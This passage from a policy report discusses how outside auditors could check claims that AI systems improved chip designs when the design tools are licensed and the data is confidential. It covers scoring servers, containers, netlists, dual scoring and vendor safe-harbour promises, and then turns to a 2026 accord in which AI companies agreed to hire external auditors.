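Outsiders without a licence could use a scoring server. They upload an AI's output, the host runs the licensed tool on it, and the server returns the result. NEOS already does something similar for optimisation problems, but in chip design the host would need the vendor's permission.

Developers can overfit an AI to a scoring server's tasks, much as solver companies can over-tune their products to known test problems. Developers who submit often also benefit from chance. Suppose a hidden test has 100 tasks, and a developer submits 20 versions of an AI that all have a true pass rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of five percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, and the developer can report only that score.

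A host can limit the number of submissions, return only rounded scores, and keep a second set of tasks for a single final test. These measures also make the server less useful to honest developers, who want detailed feedback on what went wrong.

Users also have to trust the host. A chip company may not want to upload an unreleased design to a server that a competitor or tool vendor helps to run. Si2, which has about 70 corporate members, would face this problem if it hosted such a server. Its LBC-bench leaderboard has badges for independently verified results, but Berke does not explain who verifies them.

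Auditors who have their own licence can keep designs on their own machines. The vendor or benchmark developer gives them a software container, which is a package with the scripts, settings and open programs already installed. The container connects to the auditor's copy of the licensed tool, so nobody has to share the tool. The scripts that the San Diego group released for its tests of Google's placement method serve much the same purpose.

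A container saves a lot of installation work, but it also preserves any mistake in the original setup. If the vendor's script uses a weak mode for the old circuit, every auditor who runs it unchanged will get the same inflated saving. Auditors should reproduce the published figure first and then change the questionable settings. The container may also stop working after a few years, once the vendor no longer supports the tool version it was built for.

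Releasing netlists and reports is simpler because the recipient may not need a licence, as in the example. Lu and colleagues released their reports for RTL-OPT, while Google's researchers complain that the San Diego group never sent them the netlists behind its 2023 results.

A netlist can expose a company's design or a foundry's confidential cells, so companies will often refuse to publish one. They could still show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. But a netlist describes only the finished circuit, so the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the AI or an engineer made the improvement.

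Dual scoring, which uses both an open and a licensed tool, helps an auditor who has little licence time. Suppose Yosys rates 1,000 of an AI's circuits as smaller than the originals. The auditor runs a random 50 of them in Design Compiler and finds that 30 are still smaller. An estimated 600 of the 1,000 would then also be smaller in Design Compiler, with a 95% range of roughly 460 to 740. Anyone can check the Yosys results, and the auditor needs the licensed tool for only 50 runs instead of 1,000.

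The auditor should also sample circuits that Yosys did not rate as smaller, because the open tool misses some real improvements, as it did with the large multiplexer in RTL-OPT. Scoring circuits with both tools reveals such conflicts but does not resolve them. The Synopsys figure matters more to a company that will manufacture with Synopsys tools, but a saving that appears under both tools is less likely to be specific to one of them.

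All of these arrangements work better if the vendor promises in writing not to sue auditors or revoke their licences for good-faith testing. Databricks went some way towards this when it dropped its benchmarking clause. A useful promise for chip design would let the auditor name the product and publish without the vendor's approval, because a vendor with a veto could keep unfavourable audits from readers. The vendor could still have a few weeks before publication to point out errors.

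A vendor can withdraw such permission, as several solver companies did when they left Mittelmann's rankings. The permission should therefore last until the auditor has published and answered any objections. The vendor can waive only its own rights, so the auditor would still be bound by a foundry's restrictions on its data and by export rules.

### The outside auditors of 2026

In an accord signed with President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the other three layers.

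The controls cover the dangers of AI, including its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and the risk that a model breaks into other systems. An auditor hired to assess these dangers would have no reason to check whether an AI shrank a circuit by 10%. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens did not sign the accord, so it puts no pressure on them to open their tools.

The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December but don't need minimum standards for their controls until the end of January, so an auditor could start work before there is a standard to check against. This might help if the auditor can comment on the standards before they are set.

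Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, mentions third-party software or data. That could limit some of the audits. For example, an auditor checking whether Irregular's private exercises were a sound test of OpenAI's models would need Irregular's cooperation as well as OpenAI's.

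Government testing can give reviewers early access to models. On 2 June 2026, for example, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of certain advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). But early access doesn't automatically include the commercial tools or private data needed to score a model. The UK AI Security Institute partly avoids this problem by using its own cybersecurity tasks, though outsiders then have to trust the institute instead of the companies.

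The signatories of the accord have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use these meetings to address third-party material. They could require companies to negotiate access for auditors whenever they license a tool or commission a private test. Companies would find this access much easier to negotiate before signing a contract than after an audit has begun.

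The standards should also require auditors to state what they had access to. "Externally audited" could mean that somebody read the company's summary, or that an independent team reran the model with the same tools and data. Readers need to know which before relying on the result, and an auditor could tell them in a sentence without revealing anything confidential.
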